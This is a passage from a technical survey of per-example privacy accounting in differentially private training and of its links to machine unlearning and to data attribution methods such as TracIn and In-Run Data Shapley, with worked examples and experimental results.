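Old lengths were good estimates. Yu and colleagues also computed the exact privacy loss at every step for 1,000 randomly chosen examples. The estimated and exact values of ε had a correlation above 0.99, even when the lengths were refreshed only once every two passes through the data. But an estimate can be too low, so a developer can't use it to prove a limit on ε. Clipping each gradient to the example's stored length instead of C fixes this by making the stored length a true upper limit. This barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 74.1% to 74.0%.

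### How much the totals differ

On CIFAR-10, ε ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the examples reached the maximum. MNIST is an easier task, and there only about 3% did:

| Dataset | Lowest tenth below | Median | Average | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

Examples that the model fitted badly had the highest totals. The correlation between ε and the logarithm of the final training loss was above 0.9 on all the datasets in the main experiments. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest accuracy. A high total may therefore mean that an example kept affecting the parameters but the model never learned it, as might happen if its label were wrong.

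The spread depends partly on the clipping norm. When Yu and colleagues set C to a tenth of the median gradient length at the start of training, nearly 70% of the CIFAR-10 examples reached the maximum. At 1.5 times the median, only about 2% did. An example whose gradient is ten times C gets the same entry as one whose gradient just reaches C, so a low clipping norm leaves many examples tied at the maximum.

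The totals also gave some indication of privacy risk in ordinary training. Yu and colleagues trained models without differential privacy and used the loss on each image to guess whether the image had been in the training set. They were right for 79.7% of cats and 61.4% of ships. Cats had the highest average ε of any class in private training, and ships had the lowest. On the private models, the same attack did little better than chance for every class.

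### A guarantee for one recorded history

Yu and colleagues needed a new definition for their totals, output-specific privacy. An algorithm satisfies it for an example, at a given set of outcomes, if the usual differential privacy inequality holds for every subset of that set. They use the set of training histories that match the observed run at every step except the last, where the parameters can take any value. Fixing the earlier parameters also fixes the gradients, so each step's privacy loss is a constant and the standard composition theorem applies.

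Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that the resulting guarantee is valid only if the intermediate models are not random, but DP-SGD makes them random. Suppose an example has short gradients in nine runs out of ten and reaches the clipping norm in the tenth. A developer whose run was one of the nine might compute an ε of 0.5. But the algorithm's privacy loss compares the distributions over all possible runs, so the developer couldn't have promised 0.5 before training.

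The formal definition is also weak because a single exact history has practically zero probability, so δ alone satisfies the inequality for any ε. The totals are easier to interpret as the loss of a hypothetical procedure that starts every step from the recorded parameters. This procedure has no indirect effects, because z cannot influence later gradients if the later parameters are already fixed.

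Neither approach gives each example its own valid privacy guarantee. The filter's guarantee is valid for random runs but is the same for every example. The totals of Yu and colleagues differ between examples, but they depend on the history of one run. Thudi and colleagues addressed this dependence with a composition theorem that uses averages over many runs. The dependence is less of a problem for attribution, which is often about one particular model, but the totals are then measurements rather than privacy guarantees.

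### Size without direction

An example's total limits how much it could have affected the model, and developers can lower that total by giving the example less weight. In *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this for unusual records because they are the easiest to identify, such as those of patients with rare combinations of diseases. They use a small privacy budget to score how unusual each record is, then give unusual records less weight in the model that generates the synthetic data. For a single release with Gaussian noise, halving a record's weight halves the bound on ε for that record. Reducing the weights made it much harder to detect whether an unusual record had been in a simulated dataset, but the benefit varied across three real datasets.

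*How Do Input Attributes Impact the Privacy Loss in Differential Privacy?* (Mueller, Kolek and colleagues, 2022) uses the account to explain which parts of an example its privacy loss comes from. The method divides the squared length of the example's gradient by the noise variance, then takes the derivative of the result with respect to each input attribute. For an image, this produces a map of the pixels to which the privacy loss is most sensitive. The method also works for ordinary training if the noise is left out, although the formal privacy loss is then infinite. The derivatives measure sensitivity to small changes, so unlike Shapley values, they do not add up to the example's privacy loss.

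To test whether the maps were meaningful, Mueller and colleagues tried to reconstruct chest X-rays from the gradients of a model trained without differential privacy. An image with high map values was easier to reconstruct than one with low values (0.99 similarity to the original, compared with 0.85), and the second reconstruction was worst where the map was lowest. This evidence is suggestive but covers only two images. With differentially private training, the attack failed and the maps showed no clear pattern.

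The images with high values were often unusual-looking digits, or images that did not belong in the dataset. Mueller and colleagues point out that the privacy loss depends on the length of the gradient, not on why it is long. A long gradient can come from a very informative example or from an outlier that contributes little to the model.

The direction of the gradient has no effect on the total either. Two examples with opposite gradients of equal length get the same entry, even if one lowers the loss on a query and the other raises it. An example's entries can't cancel over time, because squared lengths are never negative. If an example's gradient in the 100-step run alternated between two opposite directions, always at the clipping norm, its direct effects on the parameters would cancel under a constant learning rate, but its ε would still be 5.3, the same as if all 100 gradients had pointed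 in one direction.

An example's running total doesn't measure how far the example moved the parameters, because it ignores the learning rate. DP-SGD multiplies the summed gradients by the learning rate after adding noise, and this post-processing doesn't change the privacy loss. Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a late step that hardly moves the model adds as much to an example's total as an early step with the same gradient length, noise and sampling rate.

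## Totals for random training runs and their use in unlearning, 2023 to 2025

The totals of Yu and colleagues hold only for one recorded run. Thudi and colleagues proved a per-instance guarantee for DP-SGD that covers random runs and still gives each example its own figure. They wanted to explain why strong attacks on private image models do much worse against many examples than the worst-case ε allows. Either the attacks were too weak, or most examples in real datasets have more privacy than a worst-case bound can show.

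### How far an example moves the update

The privacy loss of a step depends on its sensitivity, the distance by which one example can move the update. For an example z in DP-SGD, this is the length of its own clipped gradient. If that gradient is u times as long as the clipping norm C, the Rényi loss of the step at order α = 2 is at most

ln(1 + q²(e^(u²/σ²) − 1)),

where q is the sampling probability and σ the noise as a multiple of C. (Higher orders add more terms of the same kind.) With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, an example whose gradient is a tenth of the clipping norm loses about 170 times less privacy in a step than one whose gradient reaches it. Yu and colleagues had already calculated the loss of each step in this way, so for ordinary DP-SGD the main advance was in how to add the losses up.

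The other examples in the batch also matter if the program divides the sum of the gradients by the actual batch size, as ordinary SGD does. An example then changes the update only as much as its gradient differs from the average of the others, so even a large gradient has little effect if it is close to that average. Thudi and colleagues derived a second bound for this case by comparing all the batches that the program could draw with and without z. On CIFAR-10, this bound was less than a tenth of the worst-case bound in the middle and at the end of training. It also fell as the batches grew, because the averages of large batches are more alike, whereas larger batches increase the privacy loss when the program uses sums.

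This second bound has little practical use so far. If the update is a true average, z can move it by C in the worst case, when the batch contains hardly any other examples. DP-SGD instead divides by the expected batch size, which is fixed, so z can move the update by only C divided by that size. With an expected batch size of 128, a developer who used true averages would need 128 times as much noise for the same worst-case guarantee.

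### Averages over the models that training may reach

Mironov's composition theorem assumes, at every step, the model that would expose z most. The theorem of Feldman and Zrnic uses the largest total that any single run could reach. This may be no better, since some very unlikely run might keep z's gradient at the clipping norm throughout, and nobody can find the largest possible total by sampling a few runs. Thudi and colleagues replace the maximum with a type of average. In simplified notation, the Rényi loss of the whole run at order α is at most

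Σₜ (1/λₜ) · ln E[exp(λₜ ρₜ(w))], with λₜ = p(αₜ − 1).

Here ρₜ(w) is the loss of step t at order αₜ if the step starts from parameters w, and E is the average over the parameters that training may have reached by then. The proof works backwards from the last step, as Mironov's does. At each step it uses Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, to separate that step's loss from the losses of all earlier steps. Each separation raises the order αₜ a little, and a higher order means a larger loss.

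The parameter p controls this trade-off. At p = 2, the order roughly doubles with every step back, which makes the bound useless for long runs. A larger p slows this growth but also increases λₜ, so the exponential gives more weight to the models that expose z most. As p goes to infinity, the average becomes the maximum again. Thudi and colleagues set p to three times the number of steps, which keeps every order below 2α.

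With this choice, the average is still close to a maximum. The 100-step run from the earlier sections has noise of 10 times the clipping norm and a worst-case ε of 5.3. If an example's gradient is a tenth of the clipping norm in every run, its ε is about 0.5, and this time the figure is a guarantee for random runs. But if the gradient stays at the clipping norm in one run out of ten, the theorem gives about 5.6, slightly more than the worst case because of the raised orders. Even if this happens in only one run out of a thousand, ε is still about 5.3. Any guarantee with δ = 0.00001 has to cover something that happens once in a thousand runs, so an example gets a low figure only if its gradients are short in practically every run.

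Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a neural network, so a developer has to train many times to estimate them. The guarantee also has to hold in both directions, so the developer needs runs with z and runs without it, and each example needs its own set of runs without it. Thudi and colleagues used ten runs for each average and found narrow confidence intervals for most examples. However, ten runs would almost always miss the one-in-a-thousand case, so the results estimate a bound but don't prove one.

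### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Thudi and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST for 10 passes through the data and a larger one on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, with enough noise for a worst-case ε of 10. Most MNIST examples had privacy losses near the worst case at the start of training, and the losses fell as the models learned. For some of the 500 CIFAR-10 examples they measured, the bound on a single step was less than a tenth of the worst-case bound, mostly in the second half of training.

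Examples that the model classified correctly had lower losses on average than those it got wrong, and the gap was widest at the end of training. Yu and colleagues had found the same pattern in single runs.

In the first few steps, the new bound was higher than the standard one. The order rises most for the earliest steps, when the gradients are still long. Unexpectedly, for the tenth of MNIST examples with the lowest losses, the improvement over the worst-case bound was disproportionately large when training used the light noise for ε = 10 rather than the heavy noise for ε = 1. This is probably because a model learns better with less noise, which shortens the gradients.

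### Unlearning by further training

If z has a low per-instance loss, training without z would have given nearly the same distribution of models. This is useful for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain examples from a trained model without retraining from scratch, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. Thudi and colleagues outline a simple method that keeps the current model as long as the losses of the deleted examples stay within a set limit, and retrains when they don't. They point out that this doesn't yet save any work, because checking the losses takes so much computation.

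In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) used the losses to predict how much extra training is needed to remove a set of examples, called the forget set. They define success by comparing the distribution of models after unlearning, μ, with the distribution from retraining without the forget set, ν. A method (α, ε)-Rényi unlearns the forget set if the Rényi divergence D_α(μ‖ν) is at most ε. The definition applies to one dataset and one forget set.

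They analyse fine-tuning, in which training continues for k more steps on the remaining data, with noise in every step. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, had proved that this works if the loss function is smooth, the gradients have a maximum length and the parameters stay inside a ball of fixed radius. Under these conditions, noisy training on a given dataset converges to a single distribution of models, whatever its starting point. A model trained with z is one such starting point, and its divergence from the final distribution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

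Chien and colleagues started their calculation from the worst-case privacy loss. Sepahvand and colleagues replaced it with P(z), the example's own loss from the composition theorem above, which bounds the divergence between models trained for the same number of steps with and without z. They calculate P(z) at order 4α. After k steps of fine-tuning, the divergence from retraining is at most

(B·P(z) + E)·e^(−ck) + r.

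B and c are constants of the training set-up, while E and r reflect how far an ordinary retraining run would still be from its final distribution when it stops. For any target ε above r, it is therefore enough to take

k ≥ (1/c) · ln[(B·P(z) + E)/(ε − r)].

The number of steps depends on the logarithm of the loss. When P(z) dominates, a loss ten times as high adds about 2.3/c steps, and a loss a hundred times as high adds about 4.6/c. The term r never shrinks, so the formula can't guarantee a divergence below r however long the fine-tuning lasts.

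The formula can't give a realistic number of steps for a neural network either. Chien and colleagues write that their bound for such non-convex problems is too loose to use in practice, and they tested only logistic regression. The guaranteed rate c can be extremely small because one of its limits contains an exponential of the squared radius divided by the noise variance. For a ball of radius 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 per step, this factor is at least e⁴⁰⁰. However, the theory predicts that examples with higher losses take longer to unlearn, which researchers can test.

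### Testing the prediction

Sepahvand and colleagues tested it mainly on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. To save computation, they estimated each example's loss from 35 checkpoints of a single training run. They could not average over runs, so their estimate is a sum of step losses along that one run, much like the totals of Yu and colleagues.

They ranked the training images by estimated loss and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each: the lowest, the highest, and three from around the quartiles and the median. For comparison, they also retrained models from scratch without each set. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining images and counted the steps until it came within 5% of the retrained models on a given measure. Each experiment was an average of ten runs. There were three measures:

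- accuracy on the forget set;
- the share of the forget set that a membership test mistook for unseen images;
- a poisoning test, which adds known random noise to the forget images before training and checks whether the model's gradients still reflect that noise.

Forget sets with higher average losses took longer to unlearn after noisy training, at several noise levels. The same was true after SGD without added noise, on all three measures. It also held for street-number photographs, a small vision transformer and a variant of fine-tuning that pushes parameters towards zero. The differences began to disappear with forget sets of 10,000 images, because the averages of such large sets are more alike.

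Sepahvand and colleagues also compared the models' parameters. After matching up equivalent neurons, they moved in a straight line from one model's parameters to another's and measured how far the loss rose on the way, which is called the barrier. Before unlearning, the barrier between the original and the retrained model was higher for sets with higher privacy losses. After fine-tuning, it was about as high as the barrier between two models retrained from scratch.

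Part of the explanation may be that a model can usually classify a typical image correctly without having trained on it, so there is little to unlearn and the original model starts close to the target. The model's prediction for an unusual image may depend on having trained on that image. The experiments also go beyond the theorem, which covers removing one example. Sepahvand and colleagues tried a bound for groups, but it gave practically the same value for sets that took clearly different amounts of time to unlearn.

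### What is left without noise

The formula for P(z) needs a noise level, which ordinary SGD doesn't have, so Sepahvand and colleagues assumed a small one of at most 0.1. To find out how much the choice mattered, they ranked the same examples under several assumptions, using ResNet-18 on the street numbers:

| Assumed noise levels | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.99 |
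| 0.0005 and 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The ranking of examples stabilizes as the assumed noise shrinks because the noise level becomes a common factor in every total. When σ (here the noise itself, not a multiple of C) is very small, an example's privacy loss at a step is roughly α‖g‖²/(2σ²), where g is the example's gradient. Assuming ten times less noise therefore multiplies every total by about 100 but hardly changes their order, which approaches the order of the examples' summed squared gradient lengths.

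At α = 8 and σ = 0.001, a single gradient of length 1 adds about four million to the total, which makes the total useless as a bound. Without noise, the true divergence is generally infinite, for the reasons given earlier. Sepahvand and colleagues mention that small irregularities in hardware and software add some randomness to real training runs, but they leave open whether this could justify their assumption.

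In a ledger of ordinary training, the summed squared lengths can indicate which examples will be harder to unlearn. They can't be used to certify that an example has been unlearned or to predict how many steps unlearning it will take.

### Cheaper measures

Sepahvand and colleagues compared the full calculation with five simpler measures that might replace it:

| Measure | When the program calculates it |
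| --- | --- |
| Privacy loss | 35 checkpoints |
| Average gradient length | Every pass (150) |
| Average confidence in the correct class | Every pass (150) |
| Gradient length in mid-training | One checkpoint |
| Gradient length at the end | One checkpoint |
| Size of the prediction error in mid-training | One checkpoint |

All five measures correlated strongly with the privacy loss. The average gradient length matched it most closely but took the most computation. The measures from one checkpoint were good enough to sort examples into broad groups.

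The full calculation was better at finding the hardest examples. Sepahvand and colleagues ranked images by privacy loss, average gradient length, average confidence and prediction error, then took the top 600, 1,000 and 2,000 from each ranking. At every size, the images with the highest privacy losses took longest to unlearn. Some of the advantage over average gradient length may come from squaring the gradient lengths, which gives more weight to the steps where an example's gradient was longest. A single checkpoint is enough for a rough ranking, but developers who want difficult cases for testing an unlearning method have a reason to save 35 checkpoints.

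### A guarantee for simpler models

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, obtained a valid guarantee for training without noise by adding the noise only when someone requests a deletion. Their program trains on the full dataset at every step and keeps one number N for each example, starting at zero. At each step it replaces N by

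cN + η‖∇ℓ(wₜ, z)‖,

where η is the learning rate and c (unrelated to the constant above) is at most 1. The number c describes how a training step affects the distance between two sets of parameters: after the step, the distance is at most c times what it was before. N is therefore an upper limit on the distance between the trained parameters and those that training without z would have produced. When a deletion request arrives, the program fine-tunes on the remaining data with noise in proportion to N.

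Unlike a privacy total, N depends on the learning rate, and it also gives less weight to early steps when c is below 1. N directly bounds counterfactual influence, the difference between the trained model and the one that training without the example would have produced, but only when that difference is measured as a distance between parameters.

Benarroch and colleagues also proved a version for noisy training of ridge regression, a type of linear model. They tested it on 38,400 image patches, with a model that estimates how far away objects are. Unlearning the median example required 11 times less noise than the uniform level that would cover every training example.

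Both results require that training steps never move two sets of parameters further apart. This holds for smooth convex losses with a small enough learning rate, but not for deep networks, where two runs that start almost identically can end far apart. Benarroch and colleagues call this the main obstacle to extending their guarantee to deep models.

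## Crediting examples with changes in the loss, 2020 to 2025

Individual privacy totals don't depend on the direction of an example's gradients, so they can't show whether the example helped or harmed the model. We can find out by comparing the direction of its gradient with that of a held-out query's gradient.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised form of training that uses one example per step. During step t, the loss on a query q changes from ℓ(wₜ, q) to ℓ(wₜ₊₁, q), and the whole change belongs to the one example that the step used. An example's influence is the total drop in the query's loss over all the steps that used it. When we add up the influences of all the training examples, the intermediate losses cancel and leave

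ℓ(w₀, q) − ℓ(w_T, q),

which is the improvement on the query from the start of training to the end. Garima and colleagues call examples with a positive influence proponents and those with a negative influence opponents.

Training on one example at a time would be far too slow in practice, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. With larger batches, the change in loss belongs to the batch as a whole, and Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide it exactly. They therefore use an approximation. For a small step, the drop in the query's loss is close to minus the dot product of the query's gradient and the change in the parameters. That change is a sum with one term for each example in the batch, so the dot product is too. Each time a batch includes z, their method, TracIn, adds

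ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

to the score of z. The term is positive if the change that z asks for also lowers the loss on q, and negative if it raises that loss. On a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so an example with a short gradient gets a small credit as well as a small privacy loss. A long gradient makes a large credit possible, positive or negative, but the credit is zero if the gradient is at right angles to the query's.

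Once training has finished, calculating the score over every step would require replaying the whole run. Garima and colleagues mostly used TracInCP, a version that needs less computation because it adds up the dot products at only a few checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters). It assumes that between consecutive checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant.

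Garima and colleagues tested this version by using each training example as its own query. The two gradients are then identical, so the score is a sum of squared gradient lengths, each multiplied by the learning rate. Apart from the learning rate, this sum also determines an example's individual privacy loss when every example takes part in every step and no gradient is clipped. They changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images to the most plausible wrong class, then trained a network and ranked the images by this score. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% under influence functions and another earlier method contained less than half of them. The score measures the size of an example's gradients but not their direction, so it can find examples that the model fits poorly but can't show whether they help or harm its predictions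 on other examples.

### The Shapley value of one step

Wang and colleagues arrived at the TracIn formula from the Shapley value. In-Run Data Shapley treats each step as a cooperative game whose players are the examples in the batch. For any subset S of the batch, they ask where the step would have ended if it had used only the gradients in S:

w̃(S) = wₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), with the sum over all examples z in S.

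The payoff of S is the resulting drop in the query's loss:

Vₜ(S) = ℓ(wₜ, q) − ℓ(w̃(S), q).

Wang and colleagues define the payoff as the loss after the step minus the loss before it, so helpful examples get negative values in their formulas. Their text, however, treats negative values as a sign of harm. The formulas below reverse the sign to match the text, so a positive credit means the example lowered the loss.

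Calculating the Shapley value exactly would require the query's loss for every subset of the batch. A batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets, and a training run has thousands of batches. Wang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the payoff with a Taylor expansion, an approximation that uses only the slope of the loss at wₜ or the slope and the curvature. Write g_q for the query's gradient and g_z for the gradient of z. With the slope alone, the payoff is

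Vₜ(S) ≈ Σ ηₜ g_q · g_z, with the sum over all z in S.

Adding z to any subset now raises the payoff by the same amount, whichever examples joined earlier. The Shapley value averages this amount over all possible orders, which leaves it unchanged:

first-order credit of z = ηₜ g_q · g_z.

This is the same as TracIn calculated at every step, which Garima and colleagues considered impractical. Wang and colleagues' derivation shows that the TracIn formula satisfies the four Shapley axioms for the approximated payoff. They also made this calculation practical with a technique based on ghost clipping.

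The second-order version includes the curvature. Let H be the Hessian of the query's loss at wₜ (influence functions use the Hessian of the training loss instead), and let G_S be the sum of the gradients in S. Then

Vₜ(S) ≈ ηₜ g_q · G_S − (ηₜ²/2) G_Sᵀ H G_S.

The last term contains products of every pair of gradients in S, so the amount that z adds now depends on which examples are already there. In a random order, each of the other examples comes before z half the time, so z takes on half of every product it shares with another example. If G is the sum of the gradients in the whole batch, including z, the result is

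second-order credit of z = ηₜ g_q · g_z − (ηₜ²/2) g_zᵀ H G.

Where the query's loss curves upwards, the correction lowers an example's credit if its gradient points the same way as the rest of the batch. Wang and colleagues conclude that duplicates share their credit. Within one step, this applies only to copies in the same batch. A copy in a later batch may also get less credit, but that is because the model has already learned from the earlier copy, so the later copy's gradient is smaller.

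### A step with two examples

Suppose that the query's gradient is (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.1 and H is the identity matrix, so the query's loss curves upwards equally in all directions. The batch contains example A with gradient (2, 0) and example B with gradient (−1, 3). The gradients add up to (1, 3), and the two formulas give these credits:

| | A | B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared gradient length | 4 | 10 | |
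| First-order credit | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second-order credit | 0.19 | −0.14 | 0.05 |

We can check the second-order credits against an actual loss function. The loss ½(x² + y²) has this gradient and Hessian at (1, 0), where its value is 0.50. The step moves the parameters to (0.9, −0.3), where the loss is 0.45, so the true improvement is 0.05. If the step had used only A, the loss would have fallen by 0.18, and if it had used only B, the loss would have risen by 0.15. A therefore adds 0.18 to the improvement when we include it first and 0.20 when we include it after B, which averages 0.19. B adds −0.15 when we include it first and −0.13 when we include it after A, which averages −0.14.

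B gets a lower credit in the second-order version mainly because it moves the parameters a long way in a direction where the query's gradient is zero. The first-order formula leaves out the effect of this movement, which raises the loss because the loss curves upwards in that direction.

If this had been a DP-SGD step with every example taking part and a clipping norm above 3.2, B's privacy loss would have been 2.5 times A's, because B's squared gradient length is 10 and A's is 4. A privacy ledger would have a larger entry for B, which raised the query's loss, than for A, which lowered it. Changing the query can also change the credits, but it doesn't affect the privacy losses. If the query's gradient were (0, 1), B's first-order credit would be 0.30 and A's would be zero.

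### What the credits add up to

Wang and colleagues calculate an example's credit for the whole run by adding up its credits from all the steps, with zero for any step that didn't use it. The linearity axiom justifies this, because the payoff of the run is the sum of the payoffs of its steps.

The efficiency axiom ensures that the exact credits in each step add up to the drop in the query's loss during that step. The credits from all steps add up to the total drop over the run, because the intermediate losses cancel, as they do in idealised TracIn. Wang and colleagues call their method, In-Run Data Shapley, a "contribution accountant", a name similar to that of the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues. Unlike the moments accountant, it divides up a change that has already happened, so it needs no noise or clipping and does not produce a bound.

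With the approximated payoffs, the total is correct only up to the Taylor error. Wang and colleagues measured this error on GPT-2 by taking random subsets of a batch and comparing the approximated payoff with the real one, after leaving out the most extreme 20% of the results:

| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | below 5% | below 2% |
| 0.0001 | below 10% | below 4% |

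Smaller steps should make the approximation better, so Wang and colleagues attribute the higher percentages at the lower learning rate to numerical error and to dividing by very small changes in loss. In the version published in 2025, they also compared the first-order credits for one batch of 16 texts with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders, and found a root mean squared error of only about 0.0003.

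Small errors in single steps can still leave a large error in the total. A query's loss can go up and down many times during training, so the net change may be much smaller than the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. The errors also may not cancel. If the query's loss curves upwards along most updates, the first-order credits overstate the improvement at most steps. In the two-example step, the credits add up to 0.10, twice the true improvement.

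The total also assumes that the run used plain SGD. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a version of Adam, so their credits may not add up to the model's actual improvement. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method can't be applied directly to Adam.

### Credits and retraining

Wang and colleagues describe the payoff of a subset S over the whole run as the change in loss if training had used only S. The payoff at each step starts from the recorded parameters wₜ, which earlier steps reached by using all the data, so the total does not describe the result of retraining on S. A model trained only on S would have had different parameters after the first step, and therefore different later gradients. The run in the definition is therefore hypothetical, like the one behind the individual privacy totals of Yu and colleagues.

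A credit of 0.2 doesn't mean that the final loss would have been 0.2 higher without the example. The credit covers the immediate effects of the steps that used the example, but not how those steps changed what the model learned from later batches.

*Local Shapley* (2026) compares In-Run credits with Shapley values from repeated retraining, for a graph neural network trained on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers and their citations. In-Run Data Shapley was much faster than the method that *Local Shapley* proposes, but its correlation with the retraining values was only about 0.34 for first-order credits and 0.35 for second-order credits. Wang and colleagues would probably not consider the low correlation a failure, because they designed their method to describe one particular run. But it means that a developer who wants to know what would happen without an example shouldn't rely on that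 example's In-Run credit alone.

The earlier example of a duplicated document shows why someone might still prefer credits. Leave-one-out retraining gives both copies a score of zero, but TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley can credit a copy whenever a step uses it and the loss on a relevant query falls. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn over influence functions. The credits describe where the model's improvement came from, and the copies did produce it, even though neither was necessary.

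### GPT-2 and the Pile

Wang and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They removed the copyrighted parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from sources such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and trained the model on the rest. Each batch contained 16 texts of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

In one experiment, they looked for harmful training data. They trained the model for 20,000 steps, using the Pile's own validation set as the query set, and about 16% of the texts ended up with negative second-order credits. They removed these texts and trained a new model on the rest with the same settings. The new model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75, and removing texts with negative first-order credits gave a similar reduction. These figures don't count the first run, which they needed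 to calculate the credits.

Some of the removed texts were clearly bad, including many blank documents from a medical archive and strings of meaningless numbers or symbols. Others looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these had negative credits because the validation set contained too little similar text. The faster training shows that removing the group helped, but not that each text's credit had the right sign.

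Filtering with influence functions also made training faster, though by slightly less. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since influence functions use only the final model, where removing one text may have almost no effect. They calculated the influence scores from only the last linear layers, so the comparison may understate how well influence functions can work.

#### Credits at different stages of training

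Wang and colleagues used a passage about matrices as the query and added up the credits of each source of text over the first 10,000 steps. Papers from ArXiv, many of which contain mathematics, received a far larger share of the credit than their share of the Pile. General web pages had positive credits in the first few steps, but these soon became negative and then approached zero. Their explanation is that a new model can learn basic grammar and common knowledge from almost any text, while later improvements on mathematics depend on more specialised texts.

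The average credit per text also shrank towards zero during training, because the model had less left to learn. If two equally useful texts differ only in their place in the shuffled data, the earlier one will therefore tend to get more credit. The difference accurately describes the run, but it would be a strange basis for paying authors.

#### Paraphrased sources

Wang and colleagues do suggest that owners of training data should receive a share of the revenue from generated text, even if the output doesn't resemble their work. Their evidence comes from an experiment with paraphrases. They took a training text and had GPT-4 write versions of it that were less and less similar, ending with a text on a related topic. For a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band that mixed traditional and alternative music, the last version was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. They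 then used each version as a query and checked where the original text ranked among about 320,000 training texts. BM25, a standard search method that compares word frequencies, served as a measure of literal similarity. The table gives the average ranks for three original texts:

| Query | First-order credit | Second-order credit | Influence function | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the original text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
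| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Related topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

For queries on a related topic, the original still ranked in the top 0.05% by credit, while BM25 ranked more than 20,000 other texts above it. The gradients evidently reflect more than shared words. But BM25 was better at finding the source of a heavier paraphrase. The sample was also very small, with only three texts.

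A high rank also doesn't show that the contribution was large. Most credits in this experiment were close to zero and a few were much higher, so a text could rank 142nd and still account for a tiny part of the improvement. The argument for royalties depends on the size of the credit, and probably also on evidence that the model would have been worse without the text.

In another test, Wang and colleagues took query texts from each source in the Pile and counted how many of the 1,000 training texts with the highest credits came from the same source. In-Run Data Shapley usually did better than influence functions. It also beat BM25 on ArXiv papers and computer code, but on legal texts BM25 scored 72.6 and its own second-order credits only 16.9. A text from another source may have helped the model more, so a low score doesn't necessarily count against the credits.

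### Credits from private training

In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) write TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley as versions of one formula, a sum of credits over the steps of a run. They point out that neither method has a limit on one example's total credit that holds for every dataset. Clipping would limit the length of g_z, but the credit also depends on the query's gradient, the learning rate and the number of steps. A published list of credits could therefore reveal that someone's data was in the training set, or that it was unusual.

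Training a model with DP-SGD can give its credits some privacy protection. Suppose a woman wants to know the credit of her own record for a public query. The first-order formula uses only her record, the query and the sequence of parameters, which DP-SGD already protects. The calculation is therefore post-processing, and telling her the result doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for the other people in the dataset. The second-order formula also uses the sum of the batch's gradients, but Fu and colleagues replace this sum with the noisy update made in training. The protection doesn't extend to publishing everyone's credits, because each person's credit is calculated directly from their record, without added noise.

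DP-SGD also changes which examples get the most credit. Fu and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with and without noise, using clipping in both cases, and compared the 100 training images with the highest scores for randomly chosen test images:

| ε | Overlap with TracIn | Overlap with second-order credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 68 | 52% | 39% |
| 7 | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 47% | 41% |

The overlap hardly depended on ε. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from ordinary differences between training runs, which would change the ranking even without noise. Finding mislabelled images still worked nearly as well with private training.

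### Choosing the query set before training

A credit at step t requires the query's gradient at wₜ, so the developer has to choose the query set before training starts. Garima and colleagues rejected the step-by-step version of TracIn as impractical partly for this reason, and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists this requirement as a key limitation of In-Run Data Shapley. Privacy totals don't have this problem, because the length of a training example's gradient doesn't depend on a query.

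Wang and colleagues reply that developers often have suitable queries in advance, such as public benchmarks or tests that a regulator requires. The credit for a set of queries is the sum of the credits for the individual queries, so a developer whose ledger has separate entries for each query can drop some or change their weights after training. But the ledger can't provide credits for a behaviour that nobody thought to include. For example, an article about coronavirus testing in San Diego had a low credit for the passage about matrices, which doesn't measure how much the model learned from the article about public health.

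Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and using them to calculate approximate credits for queries that arrive after training, as in TracInCP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the estimates may be less accurate when they use only selected checkpoints. In Garima and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled digits, the checkpoint version was only slightly worse than the step-by-step version, but the choice of checkpoints mattered. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint was better at finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one was better at finding mislabelled trucks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which checkpoints to use.

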